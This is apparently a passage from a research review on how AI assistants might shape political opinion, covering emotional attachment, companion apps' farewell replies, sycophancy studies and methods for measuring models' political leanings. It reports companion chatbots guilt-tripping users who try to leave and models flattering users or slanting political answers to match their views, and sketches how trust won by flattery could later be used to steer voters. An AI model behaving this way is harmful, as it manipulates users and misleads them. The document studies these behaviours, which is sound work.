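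The evidence for the comparison with addiction is weak. The study measured wanting with one question about sadness, which participants answered four times. Most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Such sadness does not by itself show addiction, since people also feel sad when a holiday ends. At the end of the study, 44% chose to spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it only once. On average, though, people with relationship-seeking models were no more likely to say goodbye than people with distant ones.

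Friendly models also changed what people believed about AI. Participants who talked to them rated AI 11 points higher on seeming conscious and five points higher on actually being conscious, though people who had only one conversation did not show the second effect. This is the trial's closest published result to a change in political opinion, because whether AI is conscious could become a political question, for instance in debates about AI rights. But the friendly models had claimed to have feelings, and participants may have believed those claims without being attached to the models.

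The trial also collected direct evidence on political persuasion. Half the participants debated British policies with a model that argued in favour, and rated their support for each policy before and after. Every week, the model also tried to influence participants' views on moral dilemmas and to persuade them to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The paper reports none of these results because Kirk and colleagues reserved them for a separate manuscript.

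### Loneliness, dependence and wellbeing

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a trial of similar length, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). The researchers assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with it. They detected no significant effect of these assignments on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. They had reported some early advantages for voice in the first version of the paper, but dropped that claim in the revised version.

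People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse whichever version they had. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may have turned to the chatbot more often. Trust and attachment can exist separately, but they often go together. People who trusted the chatbot more, and were more drawn to it socially, also tended to be more dependent on it.

There is also good evidence that these conversations help people. Earlier experiments by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduces loneliness, largely because people feel heard. Kirk and colleagues cite other studies that link chatbots to happier moods and fewer suicidal thoughts. In their own trial, people felt better after talking to a relationship-seeking model than after talking to a distant one, although this advantage faded over the month.

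These results are compatible, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without making someone less lonely a month later. An evening's relief is still worth having for a person with nobody else to talk to. Both four-week trials also report averages, so the chatbot could have helped some users and harmed others.

### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship, romance or support. Their makers profit from users' attachment because they earn more from subscriptions, purchases and advertising when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what such apps do when a user tries to leave.

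One paper reports a test of six popular apps in which 37% of 1,200 farewells received emotionally manipulative replies. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, as in "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave". Others tempted the user to stay with a secret or a selfie. The paper calls the farewells real, but OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the user's messages and said goodbye after only four exchanges. The test therefore shows how the apps behave, but not how an attached user would respond.

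The researchers then tested the tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low baseline, since people usually write little after saying goodbye. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would stop using the app.

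The researchers also examined real conversations with three chatbots, one of which was among the six apps. Users said goodbye in between 12% and 23% of these conversations, and the proportion rose above half among some of the longest. An app that responds to farewells in this way would mostly affect its most engaged users. Such a reply is manipulation as defined earlier, because the user has already decided to leave and the reply works on their emotions instead of giving them a reason to stay. It doesn't change anyone's politics, but it gives the app more time with its users. De Freitas and colleagues deliberately left out general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, so the 37% figure doesn't apply to them.

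### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

People also become attached to general-purpose assistants. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. GPT-4o was known for its warmth and, at one stage, for excessive flattery. Users protested its replacement under the hashtag #keep4o. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash was severe enough that OpenAI temporarily brought the model back for paying users, before withdrawing it in February 2026.

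Many of the protesters wrote as if someone had died. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes one who was "in full grief mode" and another who regretted not being able to say goodbye to "Hugh". Several blamed the company, and one warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that this was a great way to lose users' trust forever. These users stayed attached to the model while losing trust in the company that controlled it.

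In the Japanese and English comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), one user describes crying all morning, but others complain that the new model reasons badly or performs unevenly. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* therefore goes too far in interpreting the protest as grief rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. The comments also come from people who cared enough to post, so they can't show how common emotional attachment to a model is.

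The protest included organised campaigning. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme and classed 11% as being about collective action. Attachment to an assistant can evidently move people to organise, at least in its defence. There is no sign in these studies that GPT-4o asked users to do this, but a company that wanted public support against a regulator would find such users easy to mobilise.

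### Whether attachment increases political influence

No published experiment seems to measure whether emotional attachment to an assistant makes its political messages more persuasive. The British trial may provide some evidence, but its results will be hard to interpret. The researchers found that steering the model towards relationship-seeking also made it much more inclined to agree with users. If people with relationship-seeking models changed their minds more or less than other participants, either the emotional bond or the model's agreement could be the reason.

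Researchers could test whether attachment to an assistant makes people easier to persuade by giving them either a friendly or a distant assistant for several weeks, then showing everyone the same political message. Half of each group would get the message from the assistant they knew, and the other half from an unfamiliar one. If attachment matters, the familiar assistant's persuasive advantage over the unfamiliar one should be larger among people who had the friendly version.

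Emotional attachment to an AI assistant could plausibly make people easier to persuade. Gausen, a researcher at the AI Security Institute, suggests in the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* that a system could use the rapport it has built, or what it has learned through the relationship, to persuade someone more effectively. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, gives the example of a nurse who has told her employer's chatbot about her burnout, divorce and debts, and then asks it whether to accept extra shifts at reduced pay. The chatbot could use what she has told it to choose the argument most likely to work on her. The user's wish to be liked might also play a part. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) measured changes in opinion after people talked to chatbots that took sides, and offers the desire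 for social affiliation as one possible explanation.

The closest experimental evidence suggests that friendliness can make an assistant less persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) asked 407 people whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant then argued against the experts. It was less persuasive when it added greetings, praise and emojis than when it was neutral, but this disadvantage disappeared when it also tailored its explanations to the participant's background. Participants who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded. However, a few emojis from an unfamiliar assistant don't create an emotional bond, and people may accept warmth from an assistant they have used for a long time that would irritate them in a new one.

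Research on friends suggests that closeness matters in politics. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, tested reminders to vote on Facebook during the 2010 American congressional elections. Users whose reminder included photographs of friends who had voted were 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote than users whose reminder didn't. The effect spread mainly between close friends. However, the experiment measured turnout, not opinions. Human friends also have reputations, remember each other's opinions and will hear about it if someone doesn't vote, so their influence may depend on social pressure that an assistant can't exert.

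Attachment to an assistant resembles a bond with a media figure. In 1956, the sociologists Horton and Wohl called such bonds parasocial, meaning that viewers feel they know a presenter who doesn't know them. *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?* (Garthwaite and Moore, 2013) estimates that Oprah Winfrey's endorsement brought Barack Obama about a million votes in the 2008 Democratic primaries. It compares his results in places where her magazine and book club choices sold well with his results elsewhere. The study suggests that a one-sided bond can carry political influence, but it can't separate the effect of affection for Winfrey from the effects of respect for her judgement and the publicity she attracted.

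Neither kind of research provides a number for AI. An assistant replies to each user individually, like a friend and unlike a presenter. But most assistants claim to have no political views, and people who come to one for comfort may not ask it about politics, or may not take its answers seriously if they do. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, a sceptical review on the forum LessWrong, describes highly persuasive AI as an unlikely threat for now but calls for more research on long-term influence from AI companions.

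### Laws on companion and human-like AI

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It applies to chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is AI. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. They must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit content for these users. People harmed by a violation can sue.

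The law deals mainly with deception, suicide and children. Kleinert and colleagues' result gives some support to disclosure, since their AI lost its advantage over human partners when people knew it was an AI. But participants in the British trial also knew they were talking to AI, and many still became attached. An adult who has used the same assistant for a year is unlikely to learn much from a notice that it is a machine.

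China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, address attachment more directly. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 prohibited providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce addiction. Providers would have to watch for signs of dependence and intervene, and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Emotional companions would have to let users leave when they asked to, which would rule out many of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. However, a provider can detect dependence only by monitoring its users' most private conversations.

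California's law wouldn't prevent an AI companion from giving an emotionally attached adult a slanted account of a ballot measure. The Chinese draft might prevent this, because it also prohibits emotional manipulation and misleading users into unreasonable decisions. But the regulator that would enforce it also polices political content online, so it is unlikely to object to a slant in the government's favour.

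## Sycophancy and the political opinions it reinforces

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or candour. It often accompanies warmth, and the friendlier models in the British trial also agreed more with their users. However, a formal, distant model can be sycophantic too. A sycophantic advisor could entrench its user's political opinions. Its agreement could also earn the user's trust, which whoever controls the advisor might later use to change those opinions.

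Researchers measure sycophancy in different ways. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, some test whether a model accepts false claims. Others test whether it endorses what a user did in a quarrel, supports the user's existing political views or fails to question how the user describes a situation. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Political questions often have no correct answer, so researchers usually ask the same question with and without clues about the user and see whether the answer changes.

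### How ratings reward agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common form of post-training in which people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. A penalty for departing from the original model stops it from producing strange text that happens to score well.

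The reward model usually rests on the assumption that a rater's choice between answers A and B depends on the difference between their rewards, *r*(A) and *r*(B):

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

This is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, raters choose A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose A 73% of the time.

Suppose a voter says they support the school tax and asks whether their reasoning is sound. One answer agrees and another politely disagrees, but they are otherwise equally good. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the reward gap is the natural logarithm of 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.20.

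If the developer optimises the model fully, the odds of it giving the agreeing answer change as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap ÷ penalty weight)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of e^(0.20 ÷ 0.1), or about 7.4. A model that originally agreed half the time would agree 88% of the time. The table shows how much this increase depends on the raters' preference.

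| Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | Reward gap | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | New rate of agreement, if originally 50% | New rate of agreement, if originally 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 7.4 | 88% | 65% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 | 98% | 94% |

Training can therefore turn a preference too slight for any rater to notice into a strong habit. A heavier penalty weakens this effect. At a weight of 0.5, the 55% preference would raise agreement only from 50% to 60%. But the heavier penalty would also limit how much the model could learn from raters about everything else.

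*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this amplification mathematically and attributes it to the raters' preferences rather than to a faulty reward model. The analysis assumes unlimited ratings and perfect optimisation, which real training lacks. Raters also reward accuracy, and if they penalise errors more than they reward agreement, the model will learn to correct a user who gets a date wrong. In an answer about the merits of a tax, raters may find no error to penalise, so agreement with the user is more likely to decide which answer they prefer.

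### Early findings and the GPT-4o update

Research on sycophancy began with models that are now several generations old. In 2023, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that models tended to give the answer a user seemed to prefer, and that training on human feedback could make this worse. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed that assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user merely asked "Are you sure?". According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), they also found that raters chose sycophantic answers over correct ones at significant rates.

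Sycophancy became widely known as a problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and users began posting examples of its extravagant praise. OpenAI started to withdraw the update within days. In early May, it said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the tests OpenAI used to approve releases did not cover sycophancy, and the results of those tests and a trial with users had looked good.

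Training on users' thumbs-up ratings probably rewards agreement more strongly than training on hired raters' scores, because users are rating answers that agree with their own views, while hired raters usually judge answers written for somebody else.

### How often models side with their users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of sycophancy in personal advice. It tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

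That figure combines three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. In 39% of cases, these human advisers endorsed what the person had done or proposed. The models' rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean percentage points, because the paper labels each model's result with its difference from 39%. The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the forum had decided that all of these posters had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto some work, and the models endorsed the action in 47% of them.

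The Decoder describes someone who hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that the park had no bins because visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that the person's intention to clean up was "commendable" and that it was unfortunate the park had not provided bins.

The 49% figure probably overstates the difference in ordinary conversation. The human endorsement rate on the forum posts was zero only because the researchers had picked posts that the forum condemned. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in 2025 explains that the models had to answer these posts with only a verdict, so random answers would have sided with the poster half the time. On the other two sets, the researchers counted only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. For a typical model, this left 885 of the 3,027 answers to requests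 for advice. However, the researchers found the same pattern when they classified the answers in other ways.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma as the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how participants who received approval differed from those who received disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

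| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with the reply's tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, taking steps to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

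Participants trusted the approving AI more. In the live chat, they rated its competence 8% higher and its integrity 9% higher, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Neither a friendly tone nor the belief that a person had written the reply affected how far it changed their judgement of the conflict, although they trusted replies more when they thought a person had written them. Labelling the advisor as AI would therefore give little protection.

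Replies had more influence on participants who thought the source was objective. Many participants described the approving AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who asks an advisor for an outside opinion may therefore hear their own opinion repeated and mistake it for an independent one.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they lack a neutral comparison. In the live experiment, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever the user had done. Some participants may well have been in the right. People's judgement of themselves moved towards the AI's verdict, but the results don't show how much of the difference between the two groups came from flattery and how much from condemnation. The researchers left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval.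 The experiments also measured intentions immediately after a single exchange, not later behaviour.

None of these conflicts was political, but there is some evidence that flattery has a similar effect on political opinions. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) report experiments in which sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and left them overconfident.

### What memory adds

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models agree more when they have information about the user. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot in place of their usual assistant. They sent it an average of 90 messages each, on topics such as coursework, recipes, travel and health. The researchers then gave these histories to five models and asked for advice on ten conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to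 be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user might have done something wrong.

Each model answered under three conditions: with no history, with the student's full conversations, and with a memory profile. The profile was a short summary of the student, extracted from the conversations with a separate prompt. Commercial assistants use something similar to remember people between chats.

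| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The extra agreement doesn't seem to come from knowing what a particular person wants to hear. Models that understood a student's personality better were no more sycophantic towards that student. Three of the models also agreed more after long conversations that had nothing to do with the student. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information in the profiles. If so, developers could reduce the effect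 without removing memory.

The political part of the study gave a different result. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explain a possible government policy on each of ten topics, including abortion, immigration and taxes, with and without access to the student's conversations. The students then rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. On average, access to the conversations made no difference. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately from them, the student rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own views on a four-point scale.

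GPT 4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude did so for 45%, although most of the students had used the chatbot for things other than politics. A personal advisor with years of conversations would have much more evidence. But the group of students was small, the political test didn't include memory profiles, and the researchers didn't examine whether the explanations changed anyone's opinions.

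### Identity, opinion and wording

A voter can reveal their politics to an advisor by saying what kind of person they are or by giving an opinion. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the effects of the two. They had 13 models comment on 450 short news items about American policy, each containing evidence for both the left and the right. Some requests described the user as one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center, such as "Committed Conservatives". Some gave a first-person opinion, some did both and some did neither. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13 tested, scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

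All 13 models moved towards the views they associated with the user's political identity, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Most also moved towards a stated opinion, but models that were more sensitive to identity tended to be less sensitive to opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76). Llama 3.3 70B's answer moved 10.3 points to the right when the user's opinion switched from left-wing to right-wing, and 4.6 points when the user's identity did. Kimi K2.5 moved 15.8 points with identity but moved against the user's stated opinion, so a test that used only stated opinions would have missed most of its sycophancy. When a user described as a committed conservative gave a left-wing opinion, Kimi's answer moved 6.9 points to the right.

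The judging models also recorded whether each answer treated only one side as defensible, and whether it left out one side's facts or arguments.

| Information about the user | Treats one side as the only defensible one | Leaves out one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 9% |
| Identity only | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion only | 38% | 28% |
| Identity and opinion | 49% | 39% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that adaptation to identity is harder to notice, because the answers shift politically but look more balanced. This may be partly because the researchers told the models not to mention the user's identity. They also asked the models for an opinion on the news item, which a commercial assistant might have avoided giving.

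The researchers call the response to identity stereotyping, but their descriptions covered each group's politics as well as its demographics. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately in 2,700 invented biographies. Stated ideology had by far the largest effect. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberals and answers to conservatives ranged from 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects. So the models seem to adapt mainly to what users say about their politics, and much less to guesses based on their demographics.

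Users can also reveal their politics through their choice of words. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked ten models pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", on ten issues in the United States, Britain and Australia. The answers moved towards the side that uses each term, by 0.74 points on average. Changing the term reversed which side the answer supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models that anyone can download and run, and in 4.2% for the three closed commercial models.

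Results varied widely around these averages. In multiple-choice questions, the change of term reversed 20.9% of GPT-6 Luna's answers, but at most 0.9% of those from either Claude Haiku 5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Reversals were less common when models wrote freely, as they do for ordinary users. They occurred in 9.8% of pairs for the open models and 1.2% for the closed ones, although the open-model figure ranged from about 8% to 20% depending on which model judged the answers.

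Assumptions built into a question had a larger effect, 1.14 points on average. For example, one version of a question might mention the pressure that immigration puts on public services, and another its contribution to economic growth. Some of this effect isn't sycophancy, since someone who asks how to relieve pressure on public services should get an answer about relieving it. But a voter whose questions always reflect one side's assumptions may eventually take the answers as independent support for their view.

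The same sensitivity makes political audits harder to interpret, because a model's scores can change with who seems to be asking. Both studies also tested only single answers, so neither measured how far a model would adapt over months of conversation.

### From confirming opinions to steering them

Confirming a citizen's views means telling them they are right, whatever they think, while steering means moving them towards a view that someone else has chosen. A purely sycophantic advisor would be of little use to a party, because it would encourage the party's opponents as much as its supporters. It could still harm democratic debate by making both groups surer of themselves and less aware of the other side's arguments. To help one party, a controller could have the advisor flatter only that party's supporters.

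Confirmation could also make people easier to steer later, because they reasonably think better of a source that agrees with them. Suppose a voter is 80% confident in their view on each of several issues. They think an advisor is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or to be guessing. An expert would agree with the voter 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, and a guesser half the time. Each agreement multiplies the odds that the advisor is an expert by 0.74 ÷ 0.5, or 1.48. After five agreements, the voter's confidence that the advisor is an expert has risen from 50% to 88%. A sycophant would always agree five times in a row, which a real expert would do only 22% of the time.

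The voter fails to consider that the advisor might be a sycophant. Once the voter trusts the advisor, whoever controls it could have it argue for a position on a subject where the voter has no firm opinion, such as a bond issue. The voter might barely notice the change, because the advisor would not have to contradict anything the voter had said.

There is evidence for parts of this sequence. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants trusted the approving AI more and often thought it was objective. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) comes closer to testing whether agreement helps an advisor steer people. Participants talked aloud with an AI that either argued for a position or took no side, and some versions were sycophantic. Sycophancy did more to make participants feel that the AI shared their views when it argued for a position than when it took no side. It seems to have offset the disagreement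 that arguing would otherwise create. But whether the AI took a side made no significant difference to sycophancy's effect on how persuasive the AI seemed. Participants' ratings of persuasiveness also didn't match the measured changes in their opinions.

No published experiment appears to have tested the full sequence, in which an advisor earns trust by agreeing with someone and then uses that trust to change their opinion on another subject. Everything in the existing experiment happened within one conversation. A study could test the full sequence by having an assistant agree with some people for weeks, and with others only when they were right, then argue the same political case to everyone.

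The trust gained from one flattering conversation would probably add little to the effect of an endorsement. In the earlier school tax example, an endorsement raises a voter's belief to 60% if the voter is 50% sure that the advisor is impartial. If flattery increased that confidence by 8%, to 54%, the endorsement would raise the voter's belief to 61%. This is only a rough comparison, because Cheng and colleagues' trust scale doesn't measure probability. Flattery would have to build trust over many conversations to make much difference, and nobody knows whether it does or whether people tire of it.

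### When adapting to the user is legitimate

An advisor that gave everyone the same answer would often be useless. Adam Johnson, for example, wanted ChatGPT to find candidates who suited him. A socialist and a libertarian who ask the same advisor how to vote should get different recommendations. Jain and colleagues accept that people value an assistant that understands them, and that some mirroring can help in personal advice. They consider mirroring less appropriate in politics, where they think a model should recognise a user's views but also introduce others.

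Only some parts of an answer should depend on the user's values. The advisor can tell one voter that the school tax fits their priorities and another that it doesn't, but it should tell both how much the tax costs and that it has no end date. Adapting the vocabulary or choosing a familiar example is usually harmless, as long as the voter still learns about serious objections.

By this standard, a political shift in an answer does not by itself show that a model is sycophantic. The students in Jain and colleagues' study may simply have read about a policy they liked instead of one they disliked. In Fu and colleagues' study, the models left out one side's facts or arguments three times as often when the user gave an opinion. This is more worrying, because a voter who states an opinion has not asked the advisor to hide the case against it.

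### Progress in reducing sycophancy

Sycophancy varies so much between models that it can't be an unavoidable result of training on human preferences. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate it, because raters who say which answer is better can't separate quality from agreement. The paper favours training models on what they must not do. But developers can also change what they ask raters, or correct the reward's bias towards agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives such a correction and proves it optimal under the paper's assumptions, but the support it offers is purely theoretical.

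When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% in its own tests. The results of the independent tests are more mixed. GPT 5.1 became no more sycophantic when it had a student's memory profile, but without one it still found no fault with the user in 41% of cases where Reddit users had. GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, was sensitive to political wording in multiple-choice questions.

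Developers can also have a model refuse political questions when it knows the user's views, but refusals can be uneven. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of the questions that came with an invented user's biography, and it failed more often when that user was conservative. Giving a model its own political persona doesn't help much either. In Fu and colleagues' tests, a persona changed a model's starting political position but barely changed how far a user's identity or opinion moved it.

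A more promising approach would be for the assistant to generate a second answer without the user's history and compare the two. Jain and colleagues suggest that software could detect excessive agreement this way and prompt the assistant to offer other perspectives. They also suggest that the assistant show which memories it used for each answer and let users choose how much it personalises. Users could make a similar comparison themselves by following Batista's advice to use incognito mode. Earlier studies cited by Jain and colleagues found that models agree more when users state their view first, and when they present it as their own rather than someone else's. A voter may therefore get a less sycophantic answer by asking the question before giving an opinion.

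Cheng and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring sycophancy tests before a model's release, because companies have little reason to remove a trait that brings users back. Such tests would need to include memory. In the conflicts Jain and colleagues used, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers about 75% of the time when it had a student's memory profile, but 30% of the time without one, which is all a test from a new account would have detected.

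## The political leanings of language models and how they are measured

A sycophantic advisor expresses political views that match its user's. But even when a language model knows nothing about the user, its answers tend to favour one political side, which in most studies is the left. A model has a political leaning if its answers consistently favour one side on a stated measure. The measure matters because a model can lean clearly on one test and hardly at all on another.

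### Political questionnaires

The simplest method is to give a model a questionnaire written for people. Many researchers use the Political Compass Test, a website that has presented largely the same 62 statements since 2001, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The site converts the answers into two scores from −10 to +10, one for economic left versus right and one for libertarian versus authoritarian views. In 2023, Jochen Hartmann and colleagues placed ChatGPT in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, and later studies have put many other models there.

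The site keeps its scoring formula secret. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 sets of random answers and recording the scores. They found that only 18 statements affect the economic score, compared with 43 for the social score, and that one statement about monopolies affects neither. Each economic statement therefore counts for more, and switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for a social statement. If a model answered at random, its economic scores would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a single score of −2 could easily be chance.

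Random answers average out at the centre of the compass, so a small model that doesn't understand the statements can look like a moderate. A model that tends to agree with everything can look more right-wing than it is. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, counted 36 statements where agreement is right-wing and only 20 where it is left-wing. Mild agreement with all of them would put a model about 0.26 points to the right on their scale from −2 to +2. Most models score on the left, so this imbalance probably hides some of their lean.

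Debevc and colleagues also tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families under 300 combinations of conditions. Most leaned libertarian-left on average, but the language, instructions and answer format all significantly affected the scores. So did having a model write out its reasoning before it chose an answer, which is closer to how people use an advisor. The centre of the compass doesn't correspond to the centre of opinion in any particular country, so a model with a negative economic score is to the left of the test's midpoint but not necessarily to the left of Dutch or American voters.

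### Comparison with survey respondents

Comparing a model's answers with those of real people avoids having to pick an arbitrary political centre. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues did this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), using questions from Pew surveys. Leading models' answers were closer to those of educated, liberal Americans than to those of the public as a whole.

Their method uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many answers would have to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one set of answers into another. Suppose that 50% of Democrats strongly favour a policy, 30% favour it, 15% oppose it and 5% strongly oppose it. Among Republicans, the figures are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. If a model always answers "strongly favour", its distance from the Democrats is 0.3 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.75 steps. Dividing by the maximum of three steps gives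 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.67 for the Republicans, so the model is closer to the Democrats.

A model that only mildly favours the policy is also 0.25 from the Democrats, and 0.40 from the Republicans. Researchers often report the percentage of questions on which a model is closer to one party. This percentage would be the same for both answers because it measures how often a model leans towards a party, not how far it leans.

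Surveys also go out of date, and like questionnaires they force the model to choose an option. A commercial assistant would often write several paragraphs instead, or decline to take a side.

### Writing requests and users' ratings

Paul Röttger and colleagues built IssueBench to test models on the kind of writing people request. They collected 212 political issues and about 3,900 request templates, such as one for a blog post, from real conversations with chatbots. They combined these into 2.49 million prompts, with neutral, positive and negative versions, and used a model to classify the stance of each text produced. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the result as persistent biases that depend on the issue. On a subset of issues where Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American voters, the models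 were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

This is better evidence about an assistant's ordinary output than a multiple-choice test. But a stance label can't show whether a text that appears neutral omits an important fact, and each request comes from someone the assistant doesn't know.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) measured slant by having about 10,000 Americans compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Participants perceived a left-wing slant in nearly all the models, and on many questions both Democrats and Republicans did. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted and Google's the least. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, participants perceived less slant.

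Users' ratings show which answers people see as slanted, which is useful to a company that wants customers on both sides to trust it. But a voter who doesn't know that the school tax has no end date can't mark down a summary for leaving this out. The ratings could therefore miss the slants most useful to a manipulator. Some people will also call an accurate answer slanted because they dislike it.

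### Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2025, OpenAI published a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. It wrote five versions of the question on each topic, ranging from loaded conservative to loaded liberal. A model graded the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the assistant's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to answer without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier models, and that strongly worded liberal prompts reduced objectivity the most.

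OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of political bias. That share is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of answers were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

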